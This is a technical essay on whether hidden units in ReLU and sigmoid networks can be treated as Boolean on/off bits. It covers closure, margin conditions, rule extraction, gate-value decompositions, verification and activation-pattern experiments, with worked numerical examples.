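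Li and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks to reproduce truth tables. The networks got 98.7% to 99.9% of the tables entirely right, but only about 10% of the units in the first hidden layer and 20% of hidden units on average were two-valued. Li and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether such networks reason in Boolean steps. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it detects variation in a unit's magnitude but not whether anything downstream responds to that variation. The example unit, with outputs of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, would fail the test even if every later unit responded only to whether h was above zero.

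If two-level substitution of a unit's inputs never changes the unit's bit, closure must hold for that unit, because the substituted inputs carry only their bits. But closure can hold even when substitution changes the bit. One example is a network with a single input x (0 or 1) and two ReLU units, p = ReLU(9x + 1) and q = ReLU(5x). A third unit, ReLU(p − q − 2), reads them both.

| x | p | q | p − q − 2 | Third unit | p − q − 2 after substitution | Third unit after substitution |
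|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | off | 3.5 | on |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | on | −1.5 | off |

The third unit is on exactly when q is on, so closure holds. But p is on whether q is on or off, and its mean is 5.5. Substituting that mean for p's actual value removes the rise from 1 to 10 that turns the third unit on, so the third unit's bit is wrong every time.

### Descriptions that survive interventions

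In this small network, the formula "the third unit is on when q is on" is true for every input, but only because p and q rise together. The formula is misleading about how the network works, because q has a weight of −1 in the third unit's input and so makes the unit less likely to turn on. According to the formula, setting q to 0 while x is 1 should turn the third unit off. Instead, the unit's pre-activation rises from 3 to 8 and it stays on.

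A general condition from the literature on causal abstraction rules out such formulas. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require a high-level description to match the detailed system both in ordinary operation and after interventions, which set part of a system to a chosen value and let the rest run. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) requires that intervening on the detailed system and then translating the result give the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the description. Closure has this form too, with thresholding as the translation, but it compares only the cases that ordinary inputs produce.

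With on/off bits, many different interventions on a unit are described the same way. Setting h to 0.5 and setting it to 2.5 both become "set the bit to 1". But the unit that reads h with a bias of −1 stays off when h is 0.5 and turns on when h is 2.5, so the description can't be right about both.

Interventions need a domain as well. Setting h to 1,000 would disturb many networks, but h never outputs 1,000. A common solution is the interchange intervention, which sets a unit to the value it would have had on some other input. Geiger and colleagues point out that this limits interventions to values the model actually produces. The test can still be demanding. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every answer right but doesn't match the proposed high-level description when one swaps internal values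 between inputs.

The Boolean variables in such a description don't have to be the on/off bits of single units. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, one variable is true when two ReLU units have equal activations. So an on/off description of single units can fail even when the network implements a Boolean circuit.

### Readout

For readout, one picks a property P of the input or of the network's behaviour and looks for a separate model r such that

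r(b(a1), …, b(an)) = P

for all but a tolerated share of the domain. The property could be the class of an image, the part of speech of a word, or whether a layer has a large effect. The model r can be anything from a single weighted sum to another neural network, and it can combine the bits in ways that the original network doesn't.

Suppose the layer that contains h also has two units that copy x2 and x3. The bits of the three units are then x1, x2 and x3, and r can predict perfectly from them whether the next unit is on, using x1 AND (x2 OR x3). The copies give r the information that the next unit gets from the magnitude of h. But the next unit's only input is h, so closure still fails for it, and two-level substitution still gives it the wrong bit on one input in eight.

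Large layers offer many chances for this kind of redundancy. Suppose inputs belong to one of two classes, and a layer has 101 units whose bits each match the input's class 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote over all 101 bits is right about 98% of the time, regardless of the activations' magnitudes. When the units are on, their activations could range from 0.1 to 50, and the next layer could depend heavily on the differences.

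Balogh tested a readout of this type in GPT-2 Small, using eight units in the last layer to predict whether a token (a word or piece of a word) was among the 25% for which the layer's output was furthest from a linear function of its input. A simple classifier was right 79.2% of the time with the bits and 78.8% with the full activations, so he concluded that binarizing loses essentially nothing for this decision. But always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so the full activations improved on that by only about four points, and binarizing had little information to remove. Binarizing lost more when he predicted the size of the layer's output instead, with the bits explaining 22% of the variance and the full activations 36%.

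Balogh found that a bit can be readable even when the model makes little use of it. A unit in the same layer was on for 94.7% of tokens when seven other units, which are usually on, were all off, but for only 0.5% when all seven were on. Its bit is therefore a good indicator of what those seven units are doing. Yet setting the unit's output to zero changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%, so Balogh calls it diagnostic and not causal.

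### Retraining changes the question

Researchers who binarize a layer often retrain the layers above it, since those layers learned to work with graded activations. Retraining makes the result closer to a readout than to two-level substitution, because the retrained layers act as a new model that learns to use the bits.

For example, in the original network with h and the copies of x2 and x3 in one layer, the next unit has a weight of 1 on h and 0 on the two copies. After binarization, it is wrong when x = (1, 0, 0). Retraining could give it weights of 2, 1 and 1 on the three bits and a bias of −2.5. It would then be on exactly when x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is true, as before, and accuracy would return to 100%. This proves that the three bits contain enough information for the task, but the original unit ignored two of those bits and relied on the magnitude of h.

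Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, made the inference that this example warns against. They replaced the activation function in one layer of a trained image classifier with a two-valued one and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell by at most a few percentage points. They concluded that a binary variable contains most of the class information that the rest of the network uses. The experiment supports the claim about what the bits contain, but it can't show what the original upper layers used, because retraining changed them.

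The same problem arises whenever researchers study a stand-in for a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that two networks can give the same outputs using different algorithms, so a stand-in may contain circuits that the original lacks.

Leaving the weights unchanged keeps the question about the original network but makes failures harder to interpret. Jung and colleagues did not retrain, and they treat the resulting accuracy as a lower bound on the information in the bits. Layers tuned to graded activations may fail to use information that the bits contain. The on and off values may also be badly chosen, in which case the network could still work with a different pair.

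One can test whether the substituted values are bad by adjusting them while keeping every weight fixed. In the network with p and q, this doesn't help as long as the off value is 0 and the on values are positive. Since p is always on, its substituted value is constant, and since q has a negative weight, turning q on can only lower the third unit's pre-activation. The third unit depends on changes in p's magnitude, which no fixed on value for p can represent.

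## When input bits determine the output bit

The bits of a unit's inputs determine the unit's own bit if each input stays close to one "on" value or one "off" value, and the unit's pre-activation stays far enough from the point where its bit flips. How close the inputs must stay to those values and how far the pre-activation must stay from that point depend on the weights.

### The margin condition

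Give each input an "on" level and an "off" level, such as 1 and 0, and suppose that its activation is always within ε of the level that matches its bit. Write a1, …, an for the actual activations and l1, …, ln for the matching levels. The actual pre-activation is w1a1 + … + wnan + b. With every input exactly at its level it would be w1l1 + … + wnln + b. The two differ by

w1(a1 − l1) + … + wn(an − ln).

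No bracket exceeds ε in absolute value, so the difference is at most ε(|w1| + … + |wn|).

The margin is the distance between the pre-activation and the point where the bit flips. For a ReLU unit with a threshold of 0, or a sigmoid unit with a threshold of 0.5, the bit flips at a pre-activation of 0. If the margin at the exact levels is larger than ε(|w1| + … + |wn|) for every combination of input bits that occurs, no allowed error can flip the bit, so closure holds.

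For example, a unit might have weights 2, 2 and −1, a bias of −2.5, and input levels of 0 and 1. The absolute weights add up to 5, so errors of up to 0.05 in each input shift the pre-activation by at most 0.25.

| a1 | a2 | a3 | Pre-activation at the levels | Range for ε = 0.05 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.75 to −2.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.5 | −3.75 to −3.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0 |
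| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.75 to −1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.75 to −1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 |

None of the ranges includes 0, so the unit computes a1 AND a2 even when its inputs are slightly off their levels. The smallest margin is 0.5, and 0.5/5 = 0.1, so closure holds for any ε below 0.1. It can fail at ε = 0.12, where inputs of 0.88, 0.88 and 1.12 give 1.76 + 1.76 − 1.12 − 2.5 = −0.1, which turns the unit off although all three inputs are on.

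The limit is a little higher if the inputs come from sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. In the last row, the worst case is then 1 − ε for the first two inputs and exactly 1 for the third. This gives 0.5 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.125.

The input bits don't determine the output bit for a unit that fires when a1 + a2 > 1.5, where both inputs come from ReLU units with a threshold of 0. Inputs of 1 and 0.3 sum to 1.3 and leave the unit off, while inputs of 1 and 0.9 sum to 1.9 and turn it on, even though both inputs are "on" in each case. The margin condition fails because the second input has an "on" level of 0.6 with errors of up to 0.3, while the margin at that level is only 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. An input threshold of 0.5 would separate these two cases but wouldn't ensure closure in general, because inputs of 0.7 and 0.7 would both count as on and leave the unit off.

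The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier network with p and q, p outputs either 1 or 10 when it is on, so its on values are not close to any single level. The third unit still satisfies closure because p is 10 exactly when q is on. Without such a coincidence, an input needs to stay near two levels, and many units don't. Attention neurons in language models, for example, have no activation function, and in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found a single peak around zero for most of those they examined.

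### Keeping errors small across layers

The condition covers one layer at a time. For an on/off description to hold across many layers, each unit's output also has to be close to its on or off level, or the errors will grow until some later unit's margin is too small.

A steep sigmoid can do this. Suppose every unit in a deep network has the weights and bias of the example above and outputs 1/(1 + e^−kz), where z is the pre-activation and k sets the steepness. If the inputs are within ε of 0 or 1, the pre-activation is at least 0.5 − 5ε away from 0, so the output is within 1/(1 + e^(k(0.5 − 5ε))) of 0 or 1. For ε = 0.05, the pre-activation is at least 0.25 away from 0, and the output error is at most 0.05 if e^(0.25k) is at least 19, which requires k to be at least about 11.8.

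| Steepness k | Error going in | Worst error after one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 11.8 | 0.05 | 0.0497 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0067 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |

With k = 5, the error after one layer could shift the next pre-activation by 5 × 0.22 = 1.1, more than twice the smallest margin. With k = 20, errors almost vanish after two layers, and the network could be hundreds of layers deep and still get every bit right. Below a steepness of about 9.7, there is no error size for which this argument guarantees that the error won't grow.

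Making a sigmoid steeper has the same effect as scaling up its weights and bias. An ordinary sigmoid unit (k = 1) with weights 23.6, 23.6 and −11.8 and a bias of −29.5 gives the same outputs as the example unit with k = 11.8. A trained sigmoid network can therefore restore its levels, but only if training makes the weights large enough.

A ReLU restores the "off" level perfectly, but when the unit is on, it passes on all of the variation in its pre-activation. With weights 2, 2 and −1, a bias of −2.5 and inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the "on" output is either 0.5 or 1.5. If the next unit has the same weights and treats 1 as the "on" level, it receives errors of 0.5 but tolerates only errors below 0.1. Errors in the inputs make this worse. As long as the units are on, an error of 0.05 can grow to 0.25 after one layer and 1.25 after two.

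Digital circuits face the same problem with voltages. In the 5-volt TTL family of chips, a gate must treat any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2.0 volts as 1. Its output must be at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The 0.4-volt difference on each side is the noise margin, which is how much interference there can be between two gates without changing the bit. The sigmoid units with k = 20 also have a noise margin. They tolerate input errors of up to 0.05, and their output errors are at most 0.0067, which leaves about 0.043 for noise.

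Engineers can ignore the exact voltage because every gate on the board meets this specification. Ordinary training adjusts a network only to reduce the error in its final output, so hidden units meet such a specification only if doing so happens to reduce that error.

### Units with thousands of inputs

The examples so far have two or three inputs, but a unit in a language model can have thousands. Suppose a unit has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02 and an error of up to 0.05. The worst-case shift is 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 3.07. A unit with a margin of 0.5 would fail the condition, since the shift is about six times the margin.

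The shift would be that large only if every input were off by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, they mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.02 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.055. A margin of 0.5 is nine standard deviations, so in practice the bit would never flip.

This reassurance depends heavily on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the shift rises by a factor of √(1 + 3,071 × 0.01), to about 0.31. The margin is then only 1.6 standard deviations, so the bit would flip on roughly 5% of the inputs with that margin. Units in one layer respond to the same text or picture, so small correlations seem likely, though mixed positive and negative weights would cancel some of the correlations' effect.

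The margin itself is also a problem for wide units. Here the pre-activation rises by 0.02 for each additional input that is on. Unless the unit is always on or always off, some number of "on" inputs brings the pre-activation within 0.01 of the flip point. To guarantee the right bit for every combination of inputs, ε must be below 0.01/(3,072 × 0.02), or about 0.00016. A realistic claim of closure for such a unit has to be limited to the combinations that actually occur.

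Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, prove a general limit of this kind for units whose inputs are −1 or 1, with a constant input in place of the bias. If all m inputs can affect the bit, the smallest margin is at most ‖w‖/√m, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The proof is short:

- Take the input whose weight is smallest in absolute value, and call that value w_min. Since this input can affect the bit, there is some setting of the others for which flipping it flips the bit. The rest of the sum must then be smaller than w_min in absolute value.
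- Choose the sign of this input so that it works against the rest. The pre-activation is now at most w_min away from 0, so the smallest margin is at most w_min.
- Each of the m squared weights is at least w_min², so ‖w‖ is at least w_min√m. Dividing gives the limit.

The same argument limits the errors that a unit can withstand. The absolute weights add up to at least m × w_min, and the margin is at most w_min, so with levels of −1 and 1 the condition can't hold for every combination of inputs if ε is 1/m or more. Levels of 0 and 1 are half as far apart, so their limit is 1/(2m). A majority vote with equal weights withstands any error below the limit, which for levels of −1 and 1 is 1/3 with three inputs and 1/101 with 101 inputs. An exact on/off description is therefore much easier to justify for a unit with few relevant inputs.

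### Rules from sigmoid networks

Researchers in the early 1990s relied on near-binary units when they tried to turn trained networks into readable rules. One approach, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), starts from rules written by experts, such as "A holds if B and C hold", and builds a network whose units and connections match them. Training on examples then corrects the weights. The last step extracts improved rules from the network.

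*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* identifies two assumptions behind almost every method for this last step. One is that training doesn't much change what a unit stands for, so the unit for B can keep its name. The other is that every unit's activation in the trained network is always close to 0 or 1, so each unit can become a Boolean rule.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a method that produces rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". The method groups connections with similar weights, replaces the weights in each group with their average, and drops groups that can't change whether the unit is on. For example, if a unit has weights of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 and a bias of −6, averaging makes all three weights 4. The pre-activation is then −6, −2, 2 or 6 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 conditions hold, so the rule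 is "at least 2 of these 3 conditions hold".

This rule holds only if the inputs are near 0 or 1. The smallest margin is 2 and the weights add up to 12, so the output bit is still right if each input is off by less than 2/12, or about 0.17. Inputs that come from sigmoids stay between 0 and 1, which raises the limit to 2/8, or 0.25. An ordinary sigmoid gives 0.88 at a pre-activation of 2, so its output can be off by 0.12 even with perfect inputs. If these outputs go into a second unit of the same kind, its output could be off by about 0.26, slightly over the 0.25 limit for inputs to a third.

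Rule-extraction methods commonly enforced the assumption that activations are close to 0 or 1 by using a steeper sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−5z). At z = 2 this gives 0.99995, and in a chain of "2 of 3" units, errors of 0.05 shrink to less than 0.001 after one layer. Some researchers instead retrained networks to push hidden units towards their minimum or maximum activation before extracting rules.

Towell and Shavlik found that their extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the original networks. The rules also did better than those from methods that refine the experts' rules without a network. This is good evidence that the assumption was workable for KBANN networks, but those networks started out as rules, so their units had Boolean roles from the start. Similar accuracy is also a weaker result than closure, since the rules and the network could make different mistakes.

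Sigmoid networks without this head start don't always end up near 0 and 1. Elser and Lal point to an early experiment by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in which a network had to pass eight patterns through three sigmoid units and reproduce them. Three bits are just enough to give each of the eight patterns its own code. The network reproduced every pattern perfectly, but its codes often included 1/2, halfway between the two levels. If one pattern had the code (1/2, 0, 0) and another had (1, 0, 0), a threshold slightly below 1/2 would give them the same bits.

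The task didn't require these intermediate values. Elser and Lal trained a network of the same shape with a method that allows only two values per unit, and it learned a true three-bit code. The original network's training didn't discourage values of 1/2, because it penalized only errors in the final output.

### Hidden units in networks trained on Boolean tasks

If ordinary training produces on/off units anywhere, it should do so on tasks whose inputs and outputs are all bits. Two papers from 2026 use such tasks to compare ordinary networks with networks whose units can take only two values.

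Elser and Lal base their training method on their margin limit. Every unit must output exactly −1 or 1, the squared weights of a unit with m inputs must add up to m, and the margin must be at least √(m/σ), where the user chooses σ. A unit with n relevant inputs can have a margin of at most √(m/n), so n can't be larger than σ. With σ = 3, a unit can only copy one input or take a majority vote of three. If one of the three is the constant input, the vote becomes AND or OR.

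This limit on n applies if a unit receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training. Units in the upper layers of a network may not receive them all. For example, if two units always agree, a later unit can split its weight between them without changing its output, which gives it more nonzero weights than the simplest version of the gate.

On a multiplication table for two-bit numbers, the method found a circuit with nine AND and OR gates, one more than the minimum. A harder test used random circuits with five layers of 32 gates. With 256 or more examples, the method predicted the output bits for new inputs almost perfectly. Ordinary ReLU networks trained on 256 examples fitted them perfectly but got only about 74% of the output bits right on new inputs when the circuits were made of majority gates. Networks with tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1 much as a sigmoid does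 at 0 and 1, also fitted their training data perfectly but reached only 73% on new inputs with 128 examples and 79% with 512.

These results show that a network can fit Boolean data without learning the underlying circuit. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show how close the tanh units came to −1 and 1.

Li and colleagues measured the activations in their small ReLU networks and found that about 20% of hidden units were two-valued. They ran each hidden unit on every row of a truth table, rounded its outputs to six decimal places, and counted the distinct values. The 20% may overstate the share of units that switch between two values, because a unit that always outputs 0 is also counted. In their own architecture, which builds a circuit from two-input gates, every unit is two-valued by design. It got 97.1% of the tables entirely right, slightly fewer than the ReLU networks.

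They also tried a looser test, which allowed outputs to lie within 0.001 of two central values, and the overall share stayed at about 20%. That is still very strict, since the unit with weights 2, 2 and −1 still works with errors almost a hundred times larger. The looser test also fails some units that have exactly two values, because it divides a unit's outputs into a lower and an upper half and uses the median of each half as a central value. If a unit outputs 5 on one row in eight and 0 on the others, both medians are 0 and the unit fails.

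In a more direct test of whether input bits determine the output bit, Li and colleagues binarized the units and looked for those whose bit was always some Boolean function of two bits from the layer before. They found that 55% to 57% of units met this criterion. For the average unit, the best function was right on about 95% of rows. However, they report that most of the exact matches were the constant function TRUE, which ignores both inputs, so the results support an on/off description less strongly than they first appear to.

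Their choice of threshold probably explains much of this. They set each unit's threshold to its output on the all-zero input and counted the unit as on if its output was at least that high. A ReLU unit that outputs 0 on the all-zero input therefore counts as on for every input, because ReLU outputs are never negative. The example unit, h = ReLU(3x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5), would become a constant TRUE, although its bit is a copy of x1 if "on" means greater than 0. The measurement gives little information about how many of these units would satisfy closure with a sensible threshold.

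Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, examined the weights of small trained networks and found strong evidence for what they call soft Boolean logic. A unit computes "x1 AND x2" as ReLU(x1 + x2 − b), where x1 and x2 are real numbers and b is set so that the output is 0 when the AND is false and positive when it is true.

The margin depends on b. With b = 1 and exact inputs of 0 or 1, the formula gives the right answer, but a single "on" input puts the pre-activation at exactly 0, so the slightest positive error turns the unit on. With b = 1.5, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the unit can tolerate errors of up to 0.25. Adler and colleagues found that each unit in these networks takes part in computing several formulas, which interfere with one another, so some errors are unavoidable.

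A ReLU network doesn't need two-valued units to compute Boolean functions exactly. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) learn a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples and then convert it into a ReLU network. They turn each gate into a unit or a small group of units, and they don't claim that every unit has its own meaning.

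A group of neurons can represent an exact bit even if some of its members take more than two values. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is exactly x1 OR x2. The first unit outputs 0, 1 or 2, so it would fail the two-valued test of Li and colleagues. The second outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, and subtracting it reduces the 2 to 1. More generally, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 for any t below 0 and 1 for any t above 1, so a pair of ReLU units can restore both levels, while a single unit can't. A later unit that applies equal and opposite weights to the pair receives a clean bit, even though the first unit's activation has no upper limit.

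## Experiments that keep only the bits

Ordinary training rarely produces hidden units with just two output values, so the case for on/off descriptions must rest on experiments. Several groups have removed some or all of the activation magnitudes from a network and found that it lost surprisingly little accuracy. Most of them kept some graded quantity along with the bits, though, and the strength of each result depends on which quantity they kept.

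### Gate and value

Recall that a ReLU unit's output is its pre-activation q times a gate:

ReLU(q) = q · 1[q > 0].

The gate, 1[q > 0], is the activation bit for a threshold of 0, and q is the value the gate lets through or blocks. In the example unit's formula, h = x1(0.5 + x2 + x3), x1 is the gate and 0.5 + x2 + x3 is the value when the gate is open.

If we know which units in a ReLU network are on, we can write its output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, because each unit that is on passes on its pre-activation unchanged and each unit that is off outputs 0. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) uses a small network with two real-valued inputs, here called x and y. Its hidden units are a = ReLU(−0.5x + 0.5y + 1) and b = ReLU(x + y − 1), and its output is −a + b − 1.

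| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.5x + 0.5y − 3 |
| on | off | 0.5x − 0.5y − 2 |
| off | on | x + y − 2 |
| off | off | −1 |

The bits select a row of the table, but in the first three rows the output still depends on x and y. Both units are on for x = 1, y = 2 and for x = 0, y = 1.5, yet the outputs are −0.5 and −2.25.

Verifiers, which are programs that prove facts about a network's output for a whole range of inputs, rely on this structure. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, y lies between −2 and 2, and we want to prove that the output is never positive. NeuralSAT, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, gives each hidden unit a Boolean variable for "on" and searches through the combinations. Every choice also adds a linear constraint. For example, "b is on" adds x + y − 1 > 0. A separate solver then checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. In this case, the proof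 is short:

- If b is off, the output is −a − 1. This is at most −1, because a is never negative.
- If b is on, then x + y > 1. Since x is at most 1, y must be positive, so a's pre-activation is above 0.5 and a is on too.
- With both units on, the output is 1.5x + 0.5y − 3, which is at most −0.5 in the allowed range.

So the third row of the table, where *a* is off and *b* is on, never occurs. A program given only the bits couldn't have ruled it out.

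When a combination of bits is impossible, NeuralSAT records the reason as a logical clause and skips other combinations that violate it. Together with occasional restarts of the search, this let it solve 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark. The method is safe because the constraints retain everything that the bits omit, so its success isn't evidence that magnitudes are unimportant.

### Gates from one network, weights from another

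Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used the same identity to ask how much of what a network learns is in its gates. They write the output as a sum over paths, each of which starts at one input, passes through one unit in every hidden layer and ends at the output. Each path contributes its input's value times the product of the weights and gates along it.

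In the network above, one path goes from x through a, with weights −0.5 and −1, and contributes 0.5x when a is on. Another path goes through b, with weights 1 and 1, and contributes x when b is on. When both gates are on, the total is 1.5x, as in the first row of the table. (A bias acts like the weight on an extra input that is always 1.) For each path, Lakshminarayanan and Singh multiply the input by the gates along the path, and they call the list of results the neural path features. They call the list of weight products the neural path values. Each list has one entry per path, and one of their networks, with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, has about 210 billion paths.

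To separate the gates from the weights, the experiment used two networks of the same shape. The feature network supplied only gates. The value network computed pre-activations with its own weights and multiplied each one by the gate of the matching unit in the feature network. In the main test, the feature network was a frozen copy of a trained network, and the value network learned the task starting from random weights. For comparison, the test was repeated with gates from an untrained network.

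The tasks were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Only one of the two CIFAR-10 networks averages each channel over all positions before its final layers. SGD and Adam are training algorithms. The last column shows what share of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network the frozen trained gates closed.

| Network and training algorithm | Random gates | Frozen trained gates | Ordinary ReLU network | Share of gap closed |
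|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 63% |
| MNIST, Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, averaging, SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, averaging, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 95% |

In the last row, a network with copied gates and entirely new weights came within 0.7 points of the original. Lakshminarayanan and Singh also copied the gates at different points in training. With gates copied after the first 10 of 60 passes through the training images, the value network reached 72%, and each later copy did better than the one before. They concluded that almost all the useful information in a trained network is stored in its gates.

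The experiment shows that the original network's particular magnitudes are replaceable, at least for the networks in the last two rows. It doesn't show that a network can work without magnitudes, because the value network computes new ones from the photograph and passes graded numbers from layer to layer. Its units are even less switch-like than ReLU units in one respect, because the gate and pre-activation come from different networks. A unit with an open gate and a pre-activation of −3 outputs −3, where a ReLU unit would output 0.

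The random gates give an idea of how much this graded signal can do. They contain nothing learned from the photographs, yet the value network still reached 67%, where guessing would give 10%. The example unit shows how an input can affect the output without affecting the gate. If we freeze the unit's gate at x1 and retrain the rest, the unit could output x1(0.5 + x2 + x3) again, x1(5x2 − 1), or whatever else the task requires, so its output can depend heavily on x2 even though its gate depends only on x1.

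### Removing the image

A follow-up, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021), gave the photograph only to the feature network and fed the value network a constant 1, so anything the value network computed about the photograph had to come from the gates. This didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10, where it gets about 80%, or on the harder CIFAR-100. Delivering the gates to the wrong layers, for example the first layer's gates to the third, also made no significant difference in any of the 23 possible rearrangements of four layers.

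Their theory predicts both results. It describes a fully connected network with frozen gates and infinitely wide layers, whose weights start out random and independent of the gates. What such a network learns depends on the images only through a measure of similarity between each pair. Up to a constant, the similarity of two images is

(dot product of the images) × (share of units on for both in layer 1) × … × (share of units on for both in the last hidden layer).

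With a constant input, the dot product is the same for every pair, so only the gates differ between pairs. The layers' factors are multiplied together, so the order of the layers doesn't matter. Adding layers makes small differences between bit patterns count for more. If two photographs of cats share 40% of units in each of four layers, the product is 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026. For a cat and a truck that share 30%, it is 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, less than a third as much.

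This is much stronger evidence for the bits, but the gates were not strictly bits. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained both networks together, and a hard gate has no useful slope, so they used the soft gate 1/(1 + e^(−10q)), where q is the pre-activation. For q = −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, it gives 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. The gate is practically a bit when q is far from zero, but close to zero it also carries some information about the size of q. The result therefore depends on how often pre-activations fall in this narrow range.

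With hard gates, the value network's output would depend only on the bits, but units after the first layer could still take many values. If the network is fully connected and its input is constant, each first-layer unit has a fixed pre-activation, so it outputs either that number or 0. Each second-layer unit sums the contributions of the first-layer units that are on. With 100 first-layer units, it could receive up to 2^100 different sums. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a deep network trained for the purpose can work out an image's class from (nearly) binary gates.

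They also tried computing the gates with a simpler feature network that has no ReLUs, so that each gate depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels. With two larger architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, this still recovered at least 83.5% of the ordinary networks' accuracy. The remaining gap suggests that much of the value of trained gates comes from how earlier gates affect later ones.

### Activation patterns as codes

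He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, tested on/off bits directly. They ran images through a trained ReLU network and recorded only which units were on. Simple classifiers then predicted each image's class from this pattern. One of them, nearest neighbours, finds the training images with the most similar patterns and uses their labels.

Using only the bits from five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, nearest neighbours classified 98.6% to 99.5% of the digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with bits from wide, fully connected networks, it reached about 50%, and so did logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the bits per class. The networks themselves were about as accurate.

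The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks, because nearest neighbours on the raw pixels already gets about 97%. He and colleagues also report up to 99.95% accuracy for K-means, which sorts patterns into ten groups without seeing labels. They describe trying each label on each group and keeping the highest accuracy, so this figure may be for the best group only.

The paper compares the patterns to hash codes, short fingerprints that identify a piece of data, because almost every training image had its own pattern. Uniqueness alone is little evidence of what a network has learned, since a hundred units can form about 10^30 patterns and even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image a different one. The untrained network's patterns were poor for classification, as were those from the first layer of a trained network, which were also unique. Patterns from the last hidden layer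 worked about as well as patterns from the whole network. When given random noise, a network trained on digits produced fewer than one distinct pattern per five images, so the patterns are only this informative for inputs like those in training.

Many bits together can recover magnitudes that each of them omits. Suppose four units compute ReLU(t), ReLU(t − 1), ReLU(t − 2) and ReLU(t − 3). If the first three are on and the fourth is off, t must be between 2 and 3. Real units aren't spaced this evenly, but the bits from thousands of units with different weights and biases can still reveal a lot about the units' inputs. As with other readouts, this doesn't mean that the network's own units combine the bits this way, and a unit that takes only ReLU(t) as input still responds to its magnitude.

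The number of bits in which two patterns differ is also not a straightforward measure of how far apart the inputs are. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, follow the pattern along a straight line between two inputs. With one hidden layer, each bit flips at most once, so the pattern never moves back towards the starting pattern. With two or more hidden layers, it can. Take two first-layer units, ReLU(t) and ReLU(t − 1), and a second-layer unit, ReLU(ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) − 0.5), which is on only when t is between 0.5 and 1.5:

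| t | Bits of the three units | Bits that differ from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The input in the last row is the furthest from the first input, but its pattern is closer to the first pattern than the previous row's is. This folding may help explain why later layers' patterns are better for classification, since it lets very different images of the same class end up with similar bits.

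Jamil's *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* uses bits from ReLU layers to draw heat maps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. The bits take up a sixtieth of the space of the original activations. On ResNet-50, the maps beat those of the established method Score-CAM by 8% and 2% on two standard tests, which delete or restore the highlighted pixels and track the classifier's response. They took minutes to compute instead of hours. A heat map mainly has to show where the relevant units respond, and one bit per position records that.

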